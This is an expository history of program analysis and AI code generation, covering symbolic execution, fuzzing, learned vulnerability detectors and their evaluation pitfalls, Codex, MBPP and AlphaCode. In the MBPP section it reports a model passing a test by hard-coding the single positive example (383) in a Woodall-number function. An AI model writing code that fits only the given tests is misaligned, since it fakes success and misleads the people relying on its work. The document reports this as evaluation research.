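King saw that the method could not cover most programs completely. His example, a function that raises *x* to the power *y*, runs a loop *y* times, so every value of *y* produces another path. Even without loops, 30 independent tests produce 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. King's system, EFFIGY, let the user choose which branch to follow. His idealised account also assumed whole numbers of unlimited size, for which the midpoint line `(low + high) / 2` is correct.

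By the 2000s, much faster solvers had made symbolic execution practical. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler's *KLEE* (2008) presented a tool of the same name that represents machine arithmetic exactly. At each risky operation, such as a division or a memory access, KLEE uses the solver to check whether any input on the current path could make the operation fail. It chooses which path to extend partly at random and partly by how close each path is to code that no test has reached. Solving takes most of the running time, so KLEE simplifies its queries and reuses earlier answers. In one comparison, these two measures cut the average number of solver queries from 13,717 to 699 and the running time from 300 seconds to 20.

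Programs also read files and call the operating system, whose code a solver cannot analyse. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of code to imitate some 40 system calls, which let them test all 89 programs in Coreutils, the basic command-line tools of many Unix systems. After about an hour per program, KLEE's tests ran 84.5% of the lines of code, compared with 67.7% for the test suite the developers had built over fifteen years.

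KLEE found ten crashing bugs in Coreutils, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier. One was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. When `pr` replaces a tab with spaces, it calculates how many it needs from the current position on the line. Backspaces can make that position negative, which makes the result too large. With tab stops every 8 characters, `pr` could write up to 15 spaces into room for 8. Few testers would think to try that combination of backspaces and a tab. KLEE found 56 serious bugs across 452 programs.

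The coverage comparison favours KLEE in one respect. The developers' tests usually check that the output is right, whereas KLEE checked only for low-level errors and violations of conditions that programmers had written into the code. Running a line of code does not show that it works correctly. Cadar and colleagues got round this in part by comparing Coreutils with BusyBox, a separate implementation of many of the same tools. Where the two gave different results for the same input, at least one was probably wrong, which exposed errors that caused no crash. Most programs have no second implementation to compare with. The inputs were also tiny, with most runs allowing only eight bytes in a file.

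Larger programs needed a compromise, which Microsoft called whitebox fuzzing. It follows one real path at a time instead of trying to explore them all at once. The tool described in Molnar's *Whitebox Fuzzing* runs the program on an ordinary input and records the conditions along the way. With *x* = 5 in the example above, the program computes 16 and takes the safe branch, so the tool records 3*x* + 1 ≠ 100. It then reverses that condition to 3*x* + 1 = 100 and uses the solver to look for an input that satisfies it.

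Opinions differed on whether the solver was worth the trouble. The documentation for American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) describes its more sophisticated rivals as promising in experiments but unreliable and slow in practice. Microsoft had better results. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* reports that the company's tool, SAGE, detected a known vulnerability in Windows' handling of animated cursors that extensive random fuzzing had missed. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013) reports that whitebox fuzzing found a third of the bugs found by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7. But Microsoft's whitebox fuzzing used more than 400 machine-years of computing between 2007 and 2012, which few other developers could have afforded.

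### The Cyber Grand Challenge and OSS-Fuzz

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven machines received compiled programs with planted vulnerabilities, without the source code. With no human help, each had to find the vulnerabilities, prove them with inputs that attacked its rivals' copies, and patch its own copies without breaking or slowing them. ForAllSecure, a Carnegie Mellon spin-off, built the winning machine, Mayhem. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution.

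Mayhem then played against 14 of the world's best human teams in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last, although it was ahead of some of them at times. Conditions were unusually favourable to a machine because both contests used a stripped-down operating system with only seven system calls, without the complex environment of ordinary software. Still, the Challenge showed that a machine could find and repair flaws unaided, a task that DARPA later set for systems with language models in its AI Cyber Challenge.

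OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in December 2016, used more established methods on real software. Developers of important open-source projects write a short program that passes generated data to their code, and Google's computers continuously fuzz each new version. The service reports bugs privately so that developers can fix them before attackers learn of them. Within five months it had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities.

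OSS-Fuzz also builds the programs with extra checks that stop them as soon as they misuse memory. Without these checks, a fuzzer can trigger a serious fault without detecting it. Heartbleed, for example, a 2014 vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read private data from a server's memory, usually without causing a crash.

No general check of this kind exists for a program that runs normally but does the wrong thing. Suppose an online shop lets customers open one another's invoices by changing a number in the web address. The program doesn't crash or misuse memory, so a tool can recognise the fault only if someone has specified who may see which invoice. Miscalculated taxes and badly designed login procedures raise the same difficulty.

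Other faults were detectable in principle but hard to reach. Some appeared only after a long sequence of actions or with unlucky timing. Others lay behind a cryptographic check, which random inputs almost never pass and which designers make infeasible for a solver to reverse. A human expert could often read the code behind the check without having to pass it. By 2016 researchers were training statistical models to recognise vulnerable code from its text.

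## Statistical models of code and the first learned vulnerability detectors, 2007 to 2020

In 2001, Engler and colleagues showed that a tool could infer some of a project's rules by counting what its programmers usually did. By the 2010s, open-source projects had published enough code for researchers to take that idea much further. They trained statistical models to predict what a programmer would type next, write short programs and identify vulnerable functions. Models could soon do the first two within narrow limits. Researchers also reported high scores for the vulnerability detectors, but these fell sharply when others tested the detectors on more realistic code.

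### Code as predictable text

Programmers use little of the endless variety a programming language allows. Someone who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will nearly always type `;i++){` next. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) measured how predictable code is with an n-gram model, a method from speech recognition and translation.

An n-gram model predicts each token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it, by counting. With *n* = 3, the probability that token *c* follows *a* and *b* is

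*p*(*c* | *a b*) = count(*a b c*) / count(*a b*).

If `i <` occurs 1,000 times in the training code and `n` comes next 400 times, the model gives `n` a probability of 0.4. A sequence that never occurred would get a probability of zero, and most never occur, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹² three-token sequences. A technique called smoothing therefore shifts a little probability from sequences that occur in the training code to those that don't.

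Hindle and colleagues scored a model by its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ *p* over all the tokens in a text the model has not seen. The value of −log₂ *p* is 1.3 bits for the `n` above and about 10 bits for a token with a probability of one in a thousand. An average of 3 bits corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 2³ = 8 equally likely tokens, and an average of 8 bits to a choice among 256.

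The best models of English scored just under 8 bits. For ten Java projects, the score was typically between 3 and 4 bits, and sometimes below 2. Nearly all the improvement from adding context came from the first two or three tokens.

Hindle and colleagues found that their models had learned the local habits of each project as well as Java's small grammar and rigid punctuation. They trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. A model that knew only the grammar would do equally well everywhere, but each project's own model always predicted it better. Later work also suggests that syntax only partly explains why code is repetitive. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports a gap of 2 to 5 bits between code and natural language, across several languages of each kind, that widened when researchers removed the markers of syntax. *Studying the Difference Between Natural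 and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found similar repetitiveness in legal and technical English and in the English of second-language learners, and concluded that code is repetitive partly because people choose to write it that way.

Hindle and colleagues also built a tool that suggested the next token in Java code. It combined suggestions from a three-token model with those from Eclipse, a popular program for writing Java, which worked out which names the language's rules would allow. In a simulation on 200 files that the model had not seen, the combined tool saved 68,798 keystrokes when showing two suggestions, 61% more than the 42,743 saved by Eclipse alone. With ten suggestions, the gain fell to 27%. The simulation did not count the time a person spends reading suggestions. About half of the model's correct suggestions were names specific to the project, not Java keywords.

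The low figure for Java means that such a model could greatly narrow the search for a program. At 3 bits per token, about 10¹⁸ of the 10⁸⁰ possible 20-token sequences account for most of the probability. That is still far too many to test one by one, and a model of typical code has no information about what a particular user wants.

### DeepCoder

Examples of the desired result can supply that information. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, trained a neural network to extract clues from examples and pass them to a conventional search. They used a small language for handling lists of whole numbers. One of its programs keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order:

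- input: −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11
- output: −12, −20, −32, −36, −68

A person seeing only these numbers could guess much of the program, because the outputs are all negative, all divisible by 4 and in decreasing order. DeepCoder's network learned to make such guesses. It took five examples and gave a probability for each of the 34 functions and operations in the language. The search then tried programs made from the most likely functions, and added more functions whenever none of those programs worked.

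Balog and colleagues assumed for simplicity that search time grows as *C*ᵀ for programs of *T* steps built from *C* functions. A five-step search over all 34 functions would cover about 45 million combinations. If the ten functions the network ranks most likely are enough, the search covers 100,000. If the network fails to predict a function that the program needs, the search takes longer but can still succeed. The search accepts only programs that reproduce the examples.

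Earlier solvers started every task from scratch, but DeepCoder's network learned from a large collection of tasks. Balog and colleagues created these tasks automatically by generating short programs, choosing suitable inputs and running the programs to get the outputs.

On three-step programs, a search that started with the most common functions needed a time limit of 861 milliseconds to solve 60% of the test tasks. The network's predictions cut that limit to 27 milliseconds. They also cut the time the Sketch solver needed to solve a fifth of the tasks from over 1,000 seconds to about 2 seconds.

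The programs were still tiny. They could not define their own loops, and Balog and colleagues compared the hardest tasks to the simplest problems on programming-contest websites. The five examples given for each task, with numbers up to 256 in magnitude, were probably more informative than a typical user's would be. The team had also trained a network to write the whole program, but it kept up with the other methods only on programs of one or two steps.

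### RobustFill

A year later, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, got a network to write whole programs for the job that FlashFill does in Excel, reformatting text from examples. Given "January" and "jan", "February" and "feb", and so on, it should write

`ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1,3))`

which takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case. The network reads the examples character by character and then produces the program one token at a time. A mechanism called attention lets it draw on different parts of the examples for each token, instead of squeezing them all into one fixed summary. In the main comparison, attention raised the success rate from 56% to 86%.

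Devlin and colleagues also generated their training data. They trained the network on 256 million random programs, each with four examples, in about a day on two graphics cards. They tested it on 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets, giving it four examples of each task and requiring it to get six others exactly right. The best version solved 92% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the previous best neural system. Part of that gain came from a richer programming language, since about a fifth of the tasks needed a function that the earlier language lacked. FlashFill also solved 92%, though its developers had built it using these same tasks.

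The network's single most likely program reproduced the four examples only about half the time. To reach 92%, the software considered up to 1,000 candidate programs, ran them, and discarded those that contradicted the examples. This check is possible only because the network writes programs. Devlin and colleagues trained a similar network to produce the reformatted text directly. It solved 53% of the tasks, against 81% for a comparable network that wrote programs.

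RobustFill's advantage over FlashFill was clearest when the examples contained typing errors. FlashFill searches for a program that matches the examples exactly, so one or two wrong characters were enough to make it fail, and its success rate dropped to 6%. RobustFill, which was trained on examples with errors and could settle for the closest match, still solved 80%. The drawback is that purely neural methods offer no guarantee that the program is correct, as *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) notes.

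### Neural autocomplete and CodeBERT

Randomly generated programs are adequate training data for a language with a few dozen text operations. In a general-purpose language such as Python, they would look nothing like the code people write, so models had to be trained on human-written code. Such code suits autocomplete because every file already contains the right answers. A model can predict each token and then compare its prediction with what the programmer typed.

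By 2019 neural autocomplete had reached working programmers. One of the first widely used tools was Deep TabNine, which Jacob Jackson trained on about two million files from the code-hosting site GitHub. It used the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. A model of this kind could use hundreds of preceding tokens, compared with two for the 2012 Eclipse tool, so it could draw on a variable name from much earlier in the code or a hint in a comment, and could suggest the rest of a line.

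CodeBERT, which researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities released in 2020, was built to read code rather than write it. During training, they hid about 15% of the tokens in a function and its description, and the model filled them in from the text on both sides. The training data covered six programming languages and included some two million functions with written descriptions. The model had 125 million parameters, which was small by later standards. Other researchers could fine-tune it for jobs such as finding the function that matches a question in English, or deciding whether a function is vulnerable. Pretraining needed no labels, but fine-tuning the model to detect vulnerabilities required functions already labelled as vulnerable or not, and good labels turned out to be very hard to get.

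### The first learned detectors

A statistical model of code can help find faults without labelled examples. If ordinary code is predictable, a line that the model finds improbable may be a mistake. *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) reports that Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2016), found faulty lines to be less predictable on average. But a correct line can be unusual, and the model would assign a high probability to a mistake as common as the midpoint line, `(low + high) / 2`.

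Most detectors learned from known vulnerabilities. In 2007 Stephan Neuhaus and colleagues matched past security reports for Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, to the components that developers had repaired. They trained a classifier on which files each component imported and which functions it called. It identified about half of the vulnerable components, and about two thirds of the components it flagged were vulnerable. A security team could use such a tool to decide which components to read first, but it couldn't identify the flaws in them.

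In *VulDeePecker*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) tried to locate the fault without relying on experts to choose which features matter. Their system starts from calls to library functions, because many vulnerabilities involve one. If a function copies a user's name into a ten-character space, for example, VulDeePecker collects only the line that reserves the space, the lines that determine the name and the call that copies it. It then replaces names chosen by the programmer with neutral ones such as VAR1, cuts or pads the result to 50 tokens, and passes it to a neural network that reads the sequence in both directions.

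Li and colleagues assembled 61,638 of these snippets, of which 29% were vulnerable. For code from real products, they labelled a snippet as vulnerable if it contained a line that a security patch had deleted or changed, then checked the labels by hand. Only 840 of their roughly 10,700 programs came from real products. The rest came from a US government collection of test cases, many written to illustrate a particular flaw.

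VulDeePecker found 83.9% of the vulnerable snippets, and 86.9% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 0.85. On one type of flaw, its F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.47 for a commercial static analyser. In that comparison, VulDeePecker wrongly flagged 5.7% of the sound snippets overall, but 22.9% of those from real software, which made up a small part of the test.

In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) objected to artificial test cases, some of which had the words "good" or "bad" in the code. They also objected to reading code as a flat sequence. A program may change the memory address held in a pointer and, many lines later, try to release memory at the new address. The fault lies in the connection between the two lines. Devign therefore turns each function into a graph whose nodes are pieces of code. The edges show how expressions nest, which statement can run after which, where each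 variable gets and passes on its value, and the order of the text. A neural network updates every node six times using information from its neighbours, then combines the nodes to classify the function as vulnerable or not.

To build a labelled dataset, Zhou and colleagues took four large C projects, including the Linux kernel, and selected code changes whose descriptions contained security-related words. Four security researchers spent 600 hours deciding which of these changes repaired a vulnerability. The earlier version of every function changed in a repair was labelled vulnerable. The resulting dataset had 58,965 functions, 47% of them labelled vulnerable.

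Devign's F1 on the combined set was 0.73, the highest in the comparison. But the set contained so many vulnerable functions that a tool that flagged every function would have scored about 0.64. Zhou and colleagues also reported 74% accuracy on 112 functions from recently published vulnerabilities. All 112 were vulnerable, so this figure is the share that Devign caught and does not measure false alarms.

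### The base-rate problem

In real software, vulnerable functions are nowhere near 29% or 47% of the total. Suppose that a project has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. A detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which means that it wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It raises

- 80% of 100 = 80 correct alarms
- 5% of 9,900 = 495 false alarms

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or 14%. In general, if a share *b* of the functions is vulnerable, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

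precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

VulDeePecker's published recall (83.9%) and false-positive rate (5.1%) are close to those in the example. With *b* = 0.29, as in its test, the formula gives a precision of 87%, which matches the figure Li and colleagues reported. The same detector's precision would fall to 14% if *b* were 0.01.

Finding more of the vulnerabilities would barely improve the detector's precision. Even if it found all of them, only 17% of its 595 alarms would be right. With recall unchanged, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise precision to 62%. To keep false alarms below about 30% of all alarms, the level Coverity's customers tolerated, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 290 sound functions.

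A list of 575 functions may still be useful to a security team that would otherwise have to read all 10,000, since it contains 80 of the 100 vulnerabilities. It is much less useful to a developer who deals with the alarms every day.

Zhou and colleagues tested this themselves by reducing the share of vulnerable functions to 10%. Devign's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.27. That score and its accuracy of 76% imply that about four in five of its alarms were false. Three static analysers did worse, with F1 scores of 0.10 or less.

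### Re-tests on realistic code

The base rate explains only part of what went wrong. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues tested four detectors, including VulDeePecker and their own reconstruction of Devign, whose code was not public. For realistic data, they collected 18,169 functions from the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel, 9% of them vulnerable, and also used part of the Devign data. Performance dropped by about 73% on average when they applied the models directly, and by about 54% when they first retrained them on the realistic data.

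VulDeePecker's precision fell from 86.9% to 11.1%, and retraining raised it only to 17.7%. Rarer vulnerabilities explain only part of the drop. At its published recall and false-positive rate, the detector would still have had a precision of about 62% on code that is 9% vulnerable, so it must also have become much worse at telling vulnerable code from sound code.

Chakraborty and colleagues traced the problem largely to the data. In some collections, up to 68% of the samples were duplicates, so a model could score well by remembering code from its training. When they examined which parts of the code influenced the predictions, they found that models often relied on irrelevant details, such as particular variable names. They removed duplicates, balanced the training data and used a graph-based model. These changes improved precision by up to a third and more than doubled recall compared with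 the best earlier model. But they too labelled a function as vulnerable whenever a security patch had changed it.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, showed how unreliable such labels are. Three of them examined 50 functions labelled vulnerable in the Devign data and judged that only 24% were. The sample was small, but the true figure is unlikely to be much above a third. Despite the 600 hours of labelling, many of the changes had not repaired a vulnerability. Others had repaired one but had also altered sound functions, for example to adjust spacing or report more errors, and these were labelled vulnerable too. The reviewers were strict, and rejected functions if the flaw was spread over several of them. For BigVul, another popular collection, an earlier check had found 25% of such labels correct. Ding and colleagues also found that 12.7%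 of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set appeared in its training set.

They then built a cleaner collection called PrimeVul. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function the security patch changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. In their own checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. They also removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing. They trained models on older code and tested them on newer code. About 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable.

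StarCoder2, an open language model for code with 7 billion parameters, had looked good on BigVul:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 0.68 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 0.03 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 0.18 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise the fall in F1 from 0.68 to 0.03, but that fall reflects both a harder test and unsuitable training data. The drop to 0.18 is the fairer comparison. CodeBERT's F1 fell similarly, from 0.63 to 0.21. Accuracy rose slightly while F1 fell sharply, and a tool that never raised an alarm would have been 97.3% accurate.

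F1 fell partly because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured the share of vulnerabilities a model misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of the non-vulnerable functions. This measure does not depend on how common vulnerabilities are. StarCoder2 missed 90% of them. In the project with 10,000 functions, it would find about 10 of the 100 vulnerabilities and raise up to 50 false alarms.

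Another test paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which was at least 80% identical. StarCoder2 judged both functions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and called both safe in 88%. A model that has seen few vulnerable functions in training will tend to call everything safe. GPT-4's result is stronger evidence because GPT-4 had no such training, and it did no better than random guessing even when Ding and colleagues had it reason step by step.

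### Functions without their context

Better labels cannot help if the input does not contain the answer. Consider a function that copies *n* bytes into a buffer, an area of memory with room for 64:

`void store(char *src, int n) { memcpy(buffer, src, n); }`

`store` is safe if every caller first checks that *n* is between 0 and 64. If one caller passes on an unchecked length from the network, an attacker can overwrite memory. The code of `store` is the same in both cases, so no detector that reads only this function can classify it correctly in both.

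Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, argue that this is normal. In their survey of five years of research on learned detectors, nine out of ten papers defined the task as deciding whether a single function contains a security flaw. When they examined functions from the collections used in such research, they found that almost all were impossible to judge without further context. Functions labelled "vulnerable" were often dangerous only because of how other code called them, and many "safe" functions would have been dangerous with a different caller. Sejfia, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, make the narrower point that judging one unit of code at a time works well when the whole vulnerability lies inside that unit.

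A warning about `store` could be good advice on coding style, because a careful programmer would check *n* inside the function as well, but the benchmarks scored detectors on whether the function had been part of a real vulnerability. A model that beats chance on functions like `store` must rely on other cues, such as the names and habits of projects with many reported flaws, and it may fail on a new project.

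PrimeVul has cleaner labels, but it also consists of single functions, so the objection still applies. Researchers were still using it for training and testing in 2025, for example in *Learning to Focus*. A human reviewer who came across `store` would first look up its callers. Detectors that took a single function as input could not do this, but later language models could search the whole project.

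## Language models trained on public code, 2020 to 2023

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model trained mostly on text from the web. OpenAI had not set out to teach it programming, but it could write simple Python functions from a description in English. This surprised engineers at GitHub. According to GitHub (2023), someone there had asked every six months or so whether to attempt general-purpose code generation, and the answer had always been that the models weren't good enough. The models that followed GPT-3 wrote ordinary Python from a sentence or two of English, whereas DeepCoder and RobustFill had needed special-purpose languages and examples.

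### Codex

OpenAI's researchers expected a similar model to do much better if it learned from far more code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described the result, Codex. In May 2020 the researchers collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub. They dropped files that a program had probably generated, and files with very long lines or few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. They trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this code.

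OpenAI built Codex from GPT-3 models, expecting that models already trained on English would handle English descriptions better. Starting from GPT-3 made training faster but did not improve the final results, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. Adding tokens for runs of spaces, which Python uses to mark a program's structure, was more useful because it let Codex represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

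To test the models, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short problems, called HumanEval. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a plain-language description placed at the top of the function. The model writes the rest, and about eight unit tests per problem check the result. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, so 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12 (Python counts positions from 0). The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held answers to many published ones. For example, more than ten projects there contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a popular site for programming contests.

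With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval, while GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a freely available model half the size of Codex, solved 11.4%. About 8% of GPT-J's training data was code from GitHub, so even a modest share of code seems to make a large difference. GPT-3's score of zero looks odd because GitHub's engineers found that OpenAI's early model solved about half of the problems they had collected. Their problems may have been easier, and the GPT-3 model that Chen and colleagues tested had 12 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in the largest version.

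Codex did far better with more attempts. When the researchers drew 100 programs for each problem, at least one passed the tests on 70.2% of the problems. (A table in the same paper puts the figure at 72.3%.)

### Why tests replaced comparison with a reference

Before Codex, researchers usually scored generated code by comparing it with a reference solution. They often used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short sequences of tokens two texts share.

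BLEU can score a wrong midpoint function higher than a correct one. If the reference is `low + (high - low) / 2`, a model that writes `low + (high + low) / 2` has changed only one symbol, so its BLEU score is high even though the answer is wrong. A model that writes `(x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1)` is right but shares almost nothing with the reference. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in real output, where the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily on the HumanEval problems they examined.

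Later measures were designed to compare more than wording. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure and data flow of the generated program with those of a reference solution. Its scores match programmers' ratings more closely than BLEU's do, but a program that solves the problem by a different method can still score lower.

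A unit test checks what code does, regardless of how it is written, and developers commonly use such tests to decide whether to accept a change. But testing a model's output this way requires running code that nobody has read. GitHub contains malicious programs, and a model trained on it might reproduce one, so the Codex team ran all the generated code in an isolated environment.

### Estimating pass@k

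If a single program from the model passes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In practice, *p* is unknown. Researchers could generate *k* programs for each problem and record whether any of them passes, but the result would vary widely between runs. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number *n* of programs (they used 200), counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated the probability that a random selection of *k* of them would include at least one that passed.

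Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible selections, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all the problems in the benchmark.

Suppose *n* = 5, *c* = 1 and *k* = 3. There are C(5, 3) = 10 selections, and C(4, 3) = 4 of them miss the one correct program, so the estimate is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The obvious alternative, putting the observed success rate of 1/5 into the first formula, gives 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. This is lower because it treats each program as if it were put back before the next draw, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

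The counting formula, which gives 0.6, is the better method because its estimates are right on average over many runs, whatever the value of *n*. Any *k* of the *n* programs are independent draws from the model, so they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The fraction C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) is the share of selections of *k* programs in which all fail, so its average is also (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The alternative is too low on average. If half of a model's programs are correct, for example, the true pass@3 is 0.875. With five programs per run, the counting formula averages that value, while the alternative averages 0.80.

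### What 100 attempts are worth

Repeated sampling helps most on hard problems. Chen and colleagues describe a problem on which a single program from Codex has a 0.5% chance of passing. With 100 programs, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 39%.

Most of the benefit of generating many programs depends on having a way to tell which one is right. A programmer using autocomplete usually has no tests ready and wants to see one suggestion. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on self-contained functions from contest sites and open-source projects, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program each. When the researchers generated 100 programs per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to choose, it solved 77.5%.

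Codex also had trouble with instructions that a beginner could follow. One docstring said to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of the four numbers. Codex left `w` unchanged and returned only `z * w`. In another experiment, the researchers chained simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can combine two steps can normally combine several. The researchers expected a strong student who had finished an introductory course to beat Codex on HumanEval, although Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code.

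Some errors came from the training objective, because a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow faulty code with more faulty code. When the existing code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could have, even when instructed to write correct code. The gap was wider in larger models.

### From model to product

In summer 2021 GitHub and OpenAI launched a preview of Copilot, an assistant based on Codex that suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI said the version of Codex it released that summer was proficient in more than a dozen programming languages. GitHub's engineers had first built a chatbot that answered coding questions, but abandoned it once they saw how well suggestions worked inside the editor.

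The quality of the suggestions depended heavily on the text the software sent to the model. Early versions sometimes proposed Python at the top of a file meant for another language. Including the file's path largely solved this, because a name like `connectiondatabase.py` indicates both the language and the likely subject. GitHub reports an even larger gain from also including passages from the programmer's other open files that resembled the code near the cursor. This fits Hindle and colleagues' finding that each project has its own patterns. The engineers judged these changes by how often programmers accepted suggestions, which does not show whether the programmers worked any faster.

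### Google's models and MBPP

A month after the Codex paper, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, reported similar abilities in Google models trained on very little code. The training data consisted of web pages, conversations and Wikipedia, and pages containing code supplied about 0.7% of the tokens.

The Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) benchmark has 974 exercises written by people with basic knowledge of Python, each with three tests. The largest model evaluated, with 137 billion parameters, was given a few solved examples before each problem. It solved 59.6% of the problems at least once in 80 attempts, but only about one in six of the programs it wrote passed the tests. Further training on 374 problems raised the share of problems solved by about ten percentage points for most model sizes.

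The prompt included the three tests that decided the score, so a model could pass by writing code that fit only those tests. In one problem, the model had to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. The only positive example in the tests was 383, so the model wrote a function that returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. Such cases were rare. When Austin and colleagues showed the model only one of the three tests, it solved three fewer problems.

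Weak tests were a more common problem. One exercise asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. Every solution the researchers inspected removed all occurrences, and passed because no test used a word containing the letter more than twice. When they wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number the model solved fell from 33 to 29, which suggests that about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.

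Unclear descriptions, by contrast, lowered scores. On 100 problems, the largest model's success rate rose from 63% to 79% after the researchers clarified the wording and corrected the tests. In a separate experiment, up to four rounds of plain-English hints from a person raised the success rate from 30% to 65%. But even the best models were generally unable to predict a program's output for a given input, so Austin and colleagues doubted that the models understood the code they wrote.

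### AlphaCode

The problems in HumanEval and MBPP mostly describe step by step what the code should do. In a programming contest, competitors have to work out a method themselves. In one Codeforces problem, the program must decide, given two strings, whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb".

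*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) presented a DeepMind system that solved this problem. The program it wrote compares the two strings from the end. If two letters match, it moves on to the next pair. Otherwise, it skips two letters of the first string, the one Backspace replaces and the one it deletes.

The team trained models of up to 41 billion parameters on 715 GB of code in twelve languages, then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. Many of those solutions were wrong. The team kept these, labelled every solution as correct or incorrect during training, and always asked for a correct one when using the model.

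AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each new problem, half in Python and half in C++. It added random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem description to make the programs more varied. It then ran every program on the few examples in the problem statement, which eliminated more than 99% of the programs. That still left thousands, but the researchers allowed only ten submissions per problem.

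To choose those ten, the software ran the surviving programs on new inputs generated by a second model and grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. A large group is more likely to be right because correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones can fail in many ways. The new inputs didn't need known answers because the software only compared the programs' outputs with one another.

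Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. The researchers suggest that the two figures differ because stronger competitors enter more often. The average ranking ranges from the top 48.4% to the top 77.2%, depending on how long AlphaCode is assumed to have taken. AlphaCode was trained only on data from before the contests, so it could not have seen the answers, and Codeforces judged its programs using the site's own hidden tests.

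AlphaCode mostly solved the easier problems, and sampling more programs gave diminishing returns. On a separate set of recent problems, the share that it solved rose as follows:

| Programs generated per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

Drawing a thousand times as many samples added 13 percentage points. Larger models gained more from each increase in sampling, so improving the model could greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

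### General models catch up

Codex and AlphaCode were specialised systems, but by 2023 a general model could beat Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval with one attempt per problem, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also passed a simulated bar exam. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or training compute, so outsiders could not tell what had produced the improvement.

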